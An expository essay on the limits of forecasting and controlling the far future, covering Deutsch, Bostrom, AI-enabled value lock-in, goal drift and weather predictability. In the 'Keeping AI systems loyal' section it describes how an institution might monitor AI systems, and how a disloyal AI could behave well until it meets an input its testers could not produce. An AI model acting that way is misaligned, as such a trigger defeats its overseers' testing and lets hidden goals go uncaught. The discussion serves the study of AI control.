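Deutsch argues for this view in *Constructor Theory* (2012), which describes physics in terms of tasks, such as turning hydrogen into gold. If nobody could ever perform a task beyond some level of accuracy, whatever they knew, that fact would itself be a law of nature forbidding the task. So if no law forbids a task, people with enough knowledge and wealth could perform it as accurately as they liked, short of perfection.

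Deutsch's principle is hard to deny because he counts every permanent obstacle as a law of nature. For the same reason, it does not show which tasks are possible. Predicting a pinball's path for a hundred bounces may be impossible. Heninger and Johnson could accept the principle and still say that chaos and quantum noise together forbid many long-range forecasts.

The principle also applies to each task separately. The laws of nature allow a group to keep a lamp on for a century or to keep it off, but two groups with opposite aims cannot both succeed with the same lamp. So even if every outcome is achievable, an agent cannot necessarily achieve the one it wants.

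Deutsch suggests how control might outlast the people and machines that carry it out. According to legend, the Athenians preserved the ship of Theseus by replacing each plank as it decayed. The citizens who did the work died, and any written plans would have rotted too, so only information survived. Deutsch defines knowledge as information that, once it physically exists in a suitable environment, tends to keep itself in existence. The knowledge that preserved the ship had to include both the shape of the hull and ways of getting each new generation to preserve the ship and reject rival ideas. To keep control for centuries, then, an agent would have to influence the people who will later be in charge.

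Deutsch also does not think that the growth of knowledge will make the future predictable. Like Popper, he holds that nobody can know today what people will discover later. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Joe Walker, he imagines someone in 1900 trying to forecast how people will produce energy. The forecaster could not have included nuclear power, because nobody knew that radioactivity could provide it. A forecaster who somehow knew that nuclear power was coming might have concluded that fossil fuels would fall out of use and there would be no global warming. That would also have been wrong, because the forecaster could not have foreseen an environmental movement that opposed nuclear power.

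Deutsch adds that even a forecast of Mars's orbit depends on what people learn. In a million years they may know how to move Mars and have a reason to do it. The astronomers who simulate the next five billion years assume that nobody will. So as people gain more control over something, its future may become harder to predict, because it depends on their decisions. Deutsch also argues that people in a static society can predict what life will be like for their great-grandchildren if the society survives, but people in a society that keeps learning cannot, even if they know it will survive. He told Sam Harris in *Finding Our Way* that nothing guarantees the survival of civilisation or our species, but that we know in principle how both can survive.

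### Technological completion

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is closer to a forecast. He conjectures that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

The reasoning is that the order of research matters less over time. If nobody funds research on a capability now, later advances in instruments and understanding may make it easy enough to develop with little effort, or people may reach it by another route. Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if a technology is possible but too difficult for any amount of effort to produce, or if people never develop it.

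If the conjecture is true, the distant future may be easier to predict in one respect than the near future. Bostrom compares this to a traveller whose position after one hour is very uncertain, but who will certainly have arrived after five. To find out which technologies are possible, he recommends using simulations and established physics to study designs that nobody can build yet.

However, Bostrom says that obtaining a capability does not determine whether or how people will use it. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, but states have used them in only one war. Someone who knew every tool available to a civilisation in the year 5000 would still not know who ruled it or what its rulers wanted.

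### How much regularity is left to find

Some critics object that arguments from chaos would also rule out things humans have already done. If chaos kept even a superintelligence from achieving much by planning, it would keep humans from doing so too, yet humans have landed on the Moon by finding regular patterns in nature and relying on them.

These critics argue that anyone who thinks chaos severely limits later agents must show that people have already found most of the useful regularities and that little remains except noise. This would be very difficult, because the argument would have to allow for the progress that humans themselves are likely to make and rule out every way of avoiding a chaotic system or making it calmer.

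The doubling map shows how discovering a hidden regularity could make long-run prediction possible. If it starts at the fractional part of pi, 0.14159…, the results look like coin tosses. A forecaster who only measures the starting number soon can't predict them, but one who realises that it comes from pi can work out the result at any step. In 1995 mathematicians found a formula that gives a binary digit of pi without the earlier digits, so the forecaster could skip straight to the billionth step. A discovery like this would not help with a real pinball, because quantum effects and collisions with air molecules keep adding disturbances that follow no such formula.

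The objection is strong against Heninger's claim that nobody can plan a consistent strategy without prediction, but weaker against the narrower claim that better measurement brings diminishing returns in a particular chaotic system. Even if the critics are right that we shouldn't assume few regularities are left to discover, we have no good reason to assume that the undiscovered ones include laws of history that hold for millennia. New knowledge sometimes shows that people can predict less than they thought. Astronomers, for example, had less reason after 1989 to hope that they could calculate the planets' positions billions of years ahead.

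### Power and steering

In a 2015 debate, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*, Deutsch argued that all problems result from a lack of knowledge. His opponent, the astrophysicist Martin Rees, was also optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics. Rees's two views are consistent, because power over nature does not amount to the ability to steer a civilisation. Voters and rival governments react to one another's plans, unlike a virus targeted by a vaccination plan.

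Sixty years earlier, von Neumann, in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), had been even more confident about power over nature. He thought energy might be free within a few decades, and people would probably be intervening in the climate by then. They could melt ice by spreading a thin layer of dark material on it, at about the cost of building the railways. He thought the effects were difficult to predict in detail, but that science would soon be able to predict them.

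He was much less confident that anyone could direct all this power. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that nobody can separate them for long, and that competing countries have a strong incentive to break any ban. Only a worldwide authority could enforce one, and if such an authority existed, the international problems that made the ban necessary would already be solved. Deutsch discusses a similar worry from Carl Sagan, who opposed developing the means to deflect asteroids because someone could use it to steer one towards the Earth. Deutsch disagrees and thinks people should develop this technology faster.

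Von Neumann also noticed that people had used technology to do larger things in the same amount of time, until their actions could affect the whole planet. Technology had not made them react or decide much faster. In war, even a minor invention might decide the outcome before the other side could develop a response. This is a problem for control by feedback, because a controller that responds no faster than before has to correct much larger disturbances.

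Control also depends on how power is divided. If two equally strong tug-of-war teams both become a hundred times stronger, neither can move the rope where it wants any more easily than before. But if one team's pull weakens by 1 percent for a moment, the unbalanced force is a hundred times greater than it would have been before. Similarly, humanity's total power can grow enormously without any single agent gaining control over the result, and mistakes can become more dangerous. The teams could agree to pull in the same direction, but the outcome would then depend on their agreement as well as their strength.

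### The side effects of power

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton examined why actions have unexpected results. Some of his reasons concern knowledge. People may not know what the consequences will be, or they may wrongly assume that what worked before will work again. But they may also want an immediate result so much that they don't consider other effects, or act on values that make the consequences seem irrelevant. A prediction may also change people's behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true.

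Climate change fits more than one of these descriptions. The growth in energy use since 1800 came mostly from coal, oil and gas, and the warming they caused was unintended and at first unforeseen. But Arrhenius estimated the effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, and von Neumann suggested in his essay that industry might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, which he presented as a sign that people could learn to control the climate. Ten years after the essay, AIP reports, a US presidential panel suggested countering any harmful warming by reflecting more sunlight, for example with material spread on the oceans, but did not consider burning less fuel.

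So ignorance of the basic physics does not explain why emissions kept rising. People had enough power to warm the planet by more than a degree, but nobody chose the new temperature, so they influenced the climate without controlling it. Deutsch could reply that people lacked moral and political knowledge, since he counts these as knowledge too. But if every failure to act is evidence of missing knowledge, no failure could count against his claim that the right knowledge is enough.

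A better reply from optimists is that people can discover side effects and correct them. Deutsch told Walker that since human knowledge is already changing the atmosphere, people should create the knowledge to change it in the way they want. People have done this with the ozone layer. Manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators in the 1930s, and in 1974 chemists warned that these gases could destroy ozone. In 1987 governments agreed to reduce their use. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone over the Antarctic would recover to its 1980 level by about 2066. The correction seems to be working, but recovery will come more than a century after the gases were first used.

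This reply requires that solving a problem create side effects smaller than the problem itself. Suppose that solving a problem of size 1 creates side effects of size k, that solving those creates new ones of size k², and so on. If k is 0.3, the side effects left after five rounds are about a quarter of one percent as large as the original problem. If k is 1.1, they are about 60 percent larger than it. Medicine seems to have had a k well below 1, since deaths from infectious disease fell so far, but more powerful technologies may not.

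Nobody knows what k would be for the climate. In 1974 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated that burning sulphur in the stratosphere, using a few aircraft flights a day, could reflect enough sunlight to counter global warming. According to AIP, he also said that any such scheme would affect each country's climate differently, and warned that scientists could not predict the consequences. A country that lost its rain because of the scheme might try to undo it.

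People also need to survive each side effect long enough to correct it. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, whom Bostrom quotes, argue that preparing for the future requires experience and adaptable institutions, not accurate prediction. Bostrom replies that these also depend on prediction to some extent, since experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply. He adds that people may be able to avoid some traps only by seeing them in advance.

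Bostrom has also compared new technologies to beads drawn from an urn. Most are white, but a black one would destroy civilisation. Deutsch objects that each white bead reduces the number of black ones, because fundamental knowledge also protects people against dangers they have not yet discovered. He argues that a little more knowledge, such as of hygiene or irrigation, would have saved many past civilisations, and that too much scientific knowledge has never destroyed one. The last point is weak evidence, because no civilisation before the twentieth century had weapons that could destroy it within a day.

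Von Neumann noted that most first guesses about the social effects of new technology turn out to be wrong. He did not claim to know how to make technological progress safe, and thought the only safeguard left was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". This is a form of feedback that does not require anyone to foresee the distant future. But decision-makers must keep noticing mistakes while they are still small, and their successors must keep agreeing on what counts as a mistake.

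## Whether values and institutions could be held fixed for millions of years

An agent that wants to control the distant future has to rely on successors, who may come to want something else. Lock-in would solve this problem. It is a condition in which some feature of civilisation, such as its ruling values, becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time. No other proposed form of control could last as long. Lock-in also needs little prediction, because it holds a few features fixed and lets everything else vary. An institution that enforced a permanent ban on certain weapons would not need to know who will be alive in 50,000 years or what language they will speak. Like any feedback controller, it would only need to notice violations and correct them.

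Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make a detailed case that this is possible. They assume that people have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They then argue for three claims:

1. People could preserve detailed values and goals far into the future without losing any information.
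2. With enough investment, people could build institutions out of AI systems that would faithfully pursue those goals until something outside stopped them, or until the goals themselves required them to stop.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

These claims are about what is feasible, and Finnveden and colleagues say little about how likely anyone is to do it. Their argument is compatible with chaos. They measure an institution's stability by the odds that an extremely well-informed observer would give it, who still treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. They do reject the idea that nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose to do over the next thousand years.

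### Storing a goal

Writing preserves only a little of what its authors thought. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have said about a new technology, because they did not record enough of their views. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could instead store a whole mind, such as a digital emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. Whenever a new dilemma arose, the institution could start up a fresh copy and ask it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution means.

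Digital information can last much longer than the object that holds it, because a computer can compare several copies and repair a damaged one exactly. Efficient codes can make errors in a long message as rare as the user likes while using only a fixed multiple of the original storage space. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way by doing each step on several machines and using the most common answer, a method von Neumann studied in the 1950s. The extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a billion-step calculation needs about one and a half times as much of it as a million-step one.

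### A billion revisions

An AI system that learns or improves itself keeps changing, unlike a stored file, which can stay the same forever. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that an AI is certain to go wrong if it modifies itself a billion times without proving each change correct, because every change brings another chance of failure.

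Suppose each revision has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, independently of the others. The chance that the goal survives n revisions is

(1 − 10^(−6))^n.

The chance of survival falls to 50 percent after about 693,000 revisions. After a billion revisions, it is about e^(−1000), or one in 10^434. To have a 99 percent chance of surviving a billion revisions, the system would need a failure rate of about one in 100 billion per revision.

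Redundancy can achieve this without making any single copy more reliable. Suppose the institution keeps three copies, revises each one separately, and then resets any copy that disagrees with the other two. It loses the goal only if at least two copies fail at the same revision. The chance of this is about

3 × (10^(−6))² = 3 × 10^(−12).

Over a billion revisions, that adds up to a risk of about 0.3 percent. Five copies would reduce it to about one in a hundred million. Without the resets, each copy would have a 63 percent chance of corruption after a million revisions, and the majority would soon be wrong.

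The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose instead that one fault in a thousand affects every copy at once. Such a fault has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring at each revision, so the goal's chance of surviving a billion revisions falls to about 37 percent. If one fault in a hundred affects every copy, the chance is about one in 22,000. Adding copies does not help, because a shared fault corrupts all of them, however many there are.

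Finnveden and colleagues accept that errors are not always independent. If a meteor hits a computer, no error-correcting code can save the information inside it. The institution can guard against this by keeping copies in distant places, but distance does not protect against a design flaw that all the copies share. An argument that persuades one copy to abandon the goal will probably persuade the others too, since they have the same mind.

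### Keeping AI systems loyal

Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but even without errors, an AI system's goals could change as it learns about the world. If its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, new knowledge might alter them. Even a fixed goal such as "preserve democracy" could change in effect if the system's idea of democracy changed.

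Finnveden and colleagues propose that an institution should give little power to systems that have been learning for a long time. It could reset them often to an earlier state, and have less experienced copies supervise those that need to remember more. For instance, an AI doing research might study a subject at length, but copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve each new design. To detect drift, the institution could show an earlier version of a system a faithful summary of the later version's plans. If the earlier version is sure that these plans break a rule it never wanted broken, something has probably gone wrong. The institution could also present the same arguments to several copies in different orders and check whether they reach the same conclusion.

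However, tests could miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it receives an input its testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody has factorised. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system whenever it receives such an input, and using tools that reveal what it is thinking. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit the resources could develop AI transparent enough for this.

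If an argument kept corrupting its AI systems, the institution could refuse to consider that argument. A more cautious institution could stop all philosophy, or even all technological progress, to avoid dilemmas its founders had not considered. Avoidance is the best protection against faults shared by every copy of an AI system, because it keeps the copies away from the cause. But the institution would have to recognise a dangerous idea without fully understanding it, and a civilisation that stopped developing too early might be unable to leave the Earth before it became uninhabitable.

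All this assumes that people can give an AI system the goal they intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version, since human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution could ban any rival AI that was faster or cheaper. They expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up ruling the world if people never solve even this version.

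### Revolt and disaster

The third claim concerns what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order in which a single agency makes the highest-level decisions and can prevent threats to its own supremacy. Governments today depend on soldiers, police and officials, who may change sides. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if loyal AI systems did these jobs, rebels would have nobody to win over and would have to defeat the institution by force. They also argue that the institution could watch rebels closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons.

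In the extreme case, each person would have an AI guard. In 2022, chips that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's processing power rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, guards for eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times what the world economy produces. But computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade, and a thousandfold fall in price would bring the cost below 1 percent of present output. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that an institution would need so much surveillance. MacAskill adds that it might need none if it could design its digital or biological citizens to support it.

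Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that they have a one-in-10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse. If that rate stayed constant, a civilisation as vulnerable as ours would have about a 37 percent chance of avoiding both for a million years. A civilisation run by AI could do better, because asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and machines could use nuclear power until the dust cleared.

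Finnveden and colleagues allow several exceptions. Our civilisation might meet a stronger alien one, though probably not for billions of years. Usable energy will eventually run out, and an unknown physical event could disrupt the whole universe. They are also unsure about computer security, because a single attack might do more damage in a centralised world. If careful moral thinking leads everyone to the same conclusions, institutions that permit it cannot lock in many different sets of values. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought paper, argues that a dictator could avoid this by choosing never to learn what is morally right.

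They think the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption are solid, but are less sure that AI systems would keep the same goals. They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years if it stayed on Earth, since it could stop changing altogether. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

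### The record of past attempts

In 1787, John Adams predicted that America's new institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* calls these words prophetic. Two years later, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution should expire after 19 years. The political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789 and estimated that about half last less than 19 years. A constitution would have to be about 50,000 times as durable to have even odds of surviving for a million years.

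The US Constitution is still in force, but Americans have amended it 27 times, and it now forbids slavery, which it originally protected. An institution can therefore last much longer than some of the values its founders built into it.

Other attempts at permanence ended sooner. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. But suppression has sometimes had lasting results. MacAskill describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

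Finnveden and colleagues argue that this record is weak evidence about the future because technology could remove its causes. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI systems would not age, and a dominant institution could defeat any rebellion. Once people had invented every important technology, new inventions would no longer upset the social order.

The evidence is mixed on whether ending ageing would make regimes more stable. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks changes of leader were by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues also mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If so, most dictators lose power for other reasons, and immortality alone would not make their regimes last. The reply to the historical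 record therefore depends mainly on the assumption that one institution has already become dominant.

### Power that extends itself

An institution could gain the ability to last for a million years after it is founded. MacAskill describes a world government that can probably hold power for 10 years. It uses those years to find a way to hold power for the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

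A regime that renewed its power every 10 years would need 100,000 renewals to last a million years, and even a tiny risk of failure at each one would probably end it. If the first period lasted 10 years and each later one was twice as long as the last, the regime would need only 17 periods. With a 5 percent risk of failure in each, it would have about a 42 percent chance of lasting a million years. If the risk also halved with each period, from 5 percent to 2.5 and so on, its chance would be about 90 percent. No past regime has kept extending its power at this rate, so the argument depends on whether advanced AI would make it possible.

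MacAskill thinks lock-in could begin this century. He argues that AI could speed up technological progress so much that a country with a small lead would soon be far more powerful than all others. Its leaders would have an immediate reason to tighten control, since the same progress would create new weapons and ideologies that threatened them. They might also expect to live indefinitely. *Beyond Existential Risk* says that lock-in this century is at least as likely as human extinction.

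MacAskill also uses a broader idea of lock-in, taken from Finnveden and colleagues. A feature becomes locked in when its long-run outcome was uncertain and the range of likely outcomes then becomes much smaller. A dictatorship could count even if the dictator were free to change its laws but very unlikely to do so. A contest between two countries for control of the world could also count, if which country won affected everything that followed.

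### Why goals may drift anyway

Goal drift is a change over time in the aims of an agent or civilisation that its earlier aims do not endorse. An agent usually has a good reason to prevent this. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's example of an agent that loves books. If someone altered the agent to enjoy burning books, it would destroy what it had wanted to protect, so it will try hard to prevent the change. Tomasik doubts that future agents will succeed in preventing goal drift, though he regards the question as open.

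A civilisation's goals may be hard to hold fixed because they may not be written down in any one place. Human brains contain competing impulses, and economies contain many agents with different aims. If future AI systems form a society of this kind, its overall values will emerge from its members' interactions and may change whenever the balance between members changes. A government could try to give every member the same goal. Tomasik says that totalitarian states have attempted something like this with brief and moderate success, and that it might be easier with software.

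Human values have stayed fairly similar in some respects because human brains evolve slowly, but a programmer can quickly alter a machine's goals and the way it thinks. AGI might therefore speed up goal drift unless people work hard to prevent it. It could be very difficult to prove that each change to a learning system is safe, since even its designers often cannot interpret it. A less intelligent system would also have to judge whether a more intelligent successor shared its goals. Requiring human approval would not solve this if the human could not understand the decisions.

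Tomasik thinks present human values are especially unlikely to survive. He imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails getting longer and expects the trend to continue forever. People who expect moral concern to keep widening may be making the same mistake. Even if some later civilisation keeps its goals from changing, those goals may already be completely alien to us.

The economist Robin Hanson agrees that values are hard to fix. His *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) criticises MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future* for inferring too readily that what is immortal will also be stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, yet their values often change. Software does not die either, but it gradually stops working well as its surroundings change. Elsewhere, Hanson accepts that designers might isolate an AI's values from the rest of its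 code. He still expects the values of such AIs as a group to drift, because some AIs would gain influence at the expense of others.

Hanson also thinks MacAskill has not shown how one power could take over the world, except in a scenario where a single AI rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity, which Hanson considers unlikely. He worries more about a remedy MacAskill favours, a long period of moral reflection before humanity makes any irreversible choice. A central power strong enough to limit competition during this period could lock in its own values.

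Assadi uses the spread of farming as a historical example of what competition can do. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer, although early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Probably few people would have chosen this outcome, and nobody had the power to choose it for humanity.

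He argues that competition could decide the future in the same way unless there is a world government, strong cooperation between states, or a large advantage for defenders. If each of these had a 70 percent chance of arising when the others do not, there would be a 2.7 percent chance that none arises. A person would have to be very confident about at least one of them to dismiss the possibility that competition decides the future.

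Assadi and MacAskill disagree about what would happen when technology stops advancing. MacAskill expects fewer upheavals, because no new inventions would disturb those in power. Assadi thinks competition would have time to eliminate many inefficient practices that now survive because conditions change too quickly. Both may be right, because MacAskill's argument works best for a single ruling power and Assadi's for a world of many competing ones.

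### Ownership in a world of many powers

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested how values might become stable without a singleton. Wealthy people today have to rely on employees and heirs who do not fully share their values. Machines could adopt their owners' values much more closely. If more of the world's income also came from investments and less from wages, a group that owned 10 percent of the world's resources might keep 10 percent as the economy grew, and its values would keep the same share of influence. Christiano did not think this was very likely.

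Tomasik replies that some investments do much better than others. Christiano accepts this and says the shares would stay the same only on average. That is a much weaker kind of stability. Suppose two groups each own half the world's wealth, and once a decade a fair coin toss moves 1 percent of the total from one to the other. At the start, each group's expected share at any future date is half, but one group will eventually own everything, after an average of 2,500 tosses, or 25,000 years. Both groups could avoid this by investing in the whole world economy, but Tomasik points out that this works only if everyone does the same, and that some investments, such as new companies, are hard to spread in this way.

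Tomasik also doubts that property rights would last. Almost every political institution that once seemed secure eventually fell, from the dynasties of ancient Egypt to the Soviet Union, and revolutions have redistributed the wealth of ruling classes. The losses from conflict also aren't random. Germany's losses in the Second World War resulted partly from the Nazis' values, and countries often unite against a state that is becoming too powerful. Christiano concedes that if 10 percent of people held some set of values, everyone else might work together to eliminate those values.

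*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that defence could be much easier than attack between stars. An attacker would have to travel and aim accurately across light years, while the defenders could put clouds of dust in its way or threaten to destroy whatever it hoped to capture. Whoever first settled each star system might then keep it indefinitely. This would fix the distribution of power, but each group would still have to prevent its own values from drifting.

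### Fixed points, cycles and endless drift

Baumann (2020), in *Chaos theory, attractors and longtermism*, describes these possibilities in a single model. The state of civilisation at time t is

s(t) = (p, c, a).

Here p is a list of the shares of power held by different value systems, which add up to 1. The number c measures how far they cooperate, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for a perfect compromise. The number a measures technology, from 0 for none to 1 for everything that physics allows. A function f describes how the state changes:

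s(t + 1) = s(t) + f(s(t)).

At a fixed point, f is zero, so nothing changes. In a singleton, one value system has all the power, so its share is 1 and the other shares are 0. A singleton is a fixed point only if that system preserves its goals. Several value systems could instead share power stably, with or without full cooperation. Extinction, where a = 0, is also a fixed point.

A fixed point is not always an attractor. Suppose a value system's share of power, x, increases by 0.1x(1 − x) at each step. The share stays at 0 if nobody holds those values, so 0 is a fixed point. But if even a few people adopt them, the share grows towards 1, so only 1 is an attractor.

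Civilisation could also cycle. Baumann thinks cycling is more plausible for values than for technology, which tends to improve unless there is a catastrophe. Civilisation might instead follow a more complicated attractor or drift forever, or some features might settle while others keep changing.

One argument for eventual lock-in is that a civilisation in an unstable state will keep changing until it reaches a stable one, which will last. Tomasik compares this to a golf ball that rolls around until it falls into a hole. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if the chance of entering a stable state is nonzero and the same every year, civilisation will almost certainly enter one eventually. But the chance might fall over time. If it were 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, civilisation would have a one in two chance of never entering a stable state.

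Baumann is not convinced that civilisation has to settle down. By the same argument, the mix of animals and plants on Earth should have reached an equilibrium or a cycle by now. Some species have changed very little, but the mix as a whole has reached neither in billions of years. He adds that the actual world may not be in the basin of any attractor. He finds it hard to see how values could become locked in within the foreseeable future unless society were structured radically differently.

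Endless drift in values could be dangerous, because civilisation might sooner or later have both destructive technology and values that led people to use it. Baumann considers this argument very abstract, since extinction risk might fall even while values kept changing. Actions today could still permanently affect a civilisation that never stopped changing, but he thinks it would be harder to make those effects predictably good.

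## What weather forecasting shows about the limit on prediction

Weather is the best-measured test of whether nature or present ignorance limits how far ahead we can predict, because meteorologists have compared their forecasts with the actual weather every day for decades. Lorenz (1965), in *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model*, gave three possible reasons why forecasts fail. The atmosphere may not be deterministic, observations may be incomplete or inexact, and forecasting methods may be inadequate. He doubted that a lack of determinism mattered much in practice but did not rule it out. People affect the weather when they create large lakes or clear forests, so the atmosphere is strictly deterministic only if human behaviour is too.

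Tide tables are about as accurate several years ahead as several days ahead, because the tides are nearly periodic. The weather is mostly not periodic, and Lorenz showed in 1963 that when nobody knows the exact state of such a system, forecasts must get worse with range until only the periodic part, such as the seasons, remains predictable. But as Lorenz (1982) pointed out, this proves that the atmosphere is unstable without showing how soon forecasts must fail. In the 1960s he thought the limit could conceivably be a few days or a few years. In his 28-variable model, ordinary observation errors took from a few days to a few weeks to ruin a forecast, depending on the pattern of winds at the start.

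Meteorologists distinguish two limits on how far ahead the weather can be predicted. The practical horizon depends on present instruments and models, and it has lengthened considerably. The intrinsic horizon would remain even if instruments and models were nearly perfect. Only the intrinsic horizon would limit an agent much more capable than today's forecasters.

### Lorenz's argument of 1969

In ordinary chaos, a forecast can extend as far ahead as anyone likes if the initial error is small enough. In 1969 Lorenz argued that this fails for the atmosphere, because in flows with many scales, errors at the smallest scales reach the largest in a finite time, however small they start. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) gave this claim its name and argued that it was what Lorenz had meant by the butterfly.

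The argument relies on small things changing faster than large ones. A low-pressure system a thousand kilometres across contains many clouds, and each cloud contains many eddies. Errors in the clouds double faster than errors in the whole system, and errors in the eddies double faster still.

Palmer explains the consequence with a simple sum. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models, and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that observations are perfect, so this is the only source of error, and that forecasts are accurate for seven days. Forecasters then buy a bigger computer and halve the width of the boxes. The error now starts at a smaller scale and needs extra time to reach the old one. But if errors at the smaller scale grow twice as fast, the extra time is only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so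 on. The total is

7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days.

After ten halvings, the boxes would be about 10 metres wide and the forecast would be ten minutes short of the limit.

The sum has a limit only if the extra times shrink quickly enough. Errors in an eddy of size L, with a typical air speed v, spread to larger eddies in a time of roughly L/v. In three-dimensional turbulence, v is proportional to L^(1/3), so this time is proportional to L^(2/3). Each halving of L then multiplies the extra time by about 0.63, and the sum 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + … comes to about 2.7. But in some flows that are nearly two-dimensional, v is proportional to L, so L/v is the same at every scale. Each halving then adds the same amount of time, and the forecast can be extended without limit.

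The atmosphere behaves more like two-dimensional flow at the scale of large weather systems and more like three-dimensional flow below a few hundred kilometres. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, report that meteorologists accept Lorenz's theory more widely than the model behind it. The main objection to the model is that Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for three-dimensional turbulence. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) found that in a purely two-dimensional fluid, the interaction of many eddies can make the large-scale motion more predictable.

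The equations of fluid motion are deterministic, so a forecast with no error at all might stay correct for ever. Palmer argues that having even an extremely small error is very different from having none. However, nobody has proved that the equations behave as Lorenz suggested, and the question is related to an unsolved problem about whether their solutions always stay smooth. In real air, viscosity also smooths out the smallest eddies, at scales of about a millimetre. Below that scale, errors grow exponentially, as in ordinary chaos, and better measurement would again extend the forecast without limit. But the errors grow so fast there that measuring a thousand times more accurately would extend it by only seconds.

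### The two-week estimate

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the estimate that weather is predictable for about two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though people often credit Lorenz. In an early computer model of the atmosphere, errors doubled every five days. At that rate an error grows eightfold in 15 days, which is enough to ruin a forecast if the error starts at about an eighth of its maximum. The original estimate therefore came from ordinary exponential growth in a crude model, not from the sum Lorenz published three years later.

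Forecasts have since come closer to reaching two weeks ahead. Meteorologists score a forecast by how well its predicted departures from normal pressure patterns match the real ones. A perfect score is 1, and they usually count a forecast as useful if it scores at least 0.6. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, report that the best forecasts stayed useful for about 10 days when they wrote, up from about 7 days thirty years earlier. Five-day forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks in 2016 were more accurate than two-day forecasts in 1990.

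To estimate how much further this could go, Zhang and colleagues used the European weather centre's model, which had boxes about 9 kilometres wide. They ran groups of ten forecasts from slightly different starting states, on three dates in winter and three in summer. The differences were as large as the real uncertainty about the weather in one set of forecasts and ten times smaller in the other, which made the energy of the error a hundred times smaller. Forecasts in the first set became unrelated to each other after 10 to 12 days and those in the second after 14 or 15, so reducing the starting uncertainty tenfold gained three to five days.

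The errors first appeared where it was raining and spread from there. After three days, they could appear anywhere in the middle latitudes. In one winter case, the 15-day forecast missed a severe cold spell in northern Europe. Another forecast, from an almost identical starting state, predicted extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures were normal or slightly warm.

Zhang and colleagues found that a simple formula describes this growth well:

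dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε).

Here ε is the energy of the error as a share of its maximum, α is the rate at which large-scale errors grow, and β represents the new error that small-scale processes such as thunderstorms keep adding. If β is zero, the error grows exponentially at first. A positive β makes the error grow even when it starts at zero. Suppose α is 0.7 per day and a forecast fails when ε reaches 0.5. These values are only illustrative, but they show how much difference a very small β makes.

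| Initial error, as a share of the maximum | Length of forecast if β = 0 | Length of forecast if β = 0.0005 per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 6.6 days | 6.5 days |
| 0.01 percent | 13.2 days | 10.2 days |
| None | Unlimited | 10.3 days |

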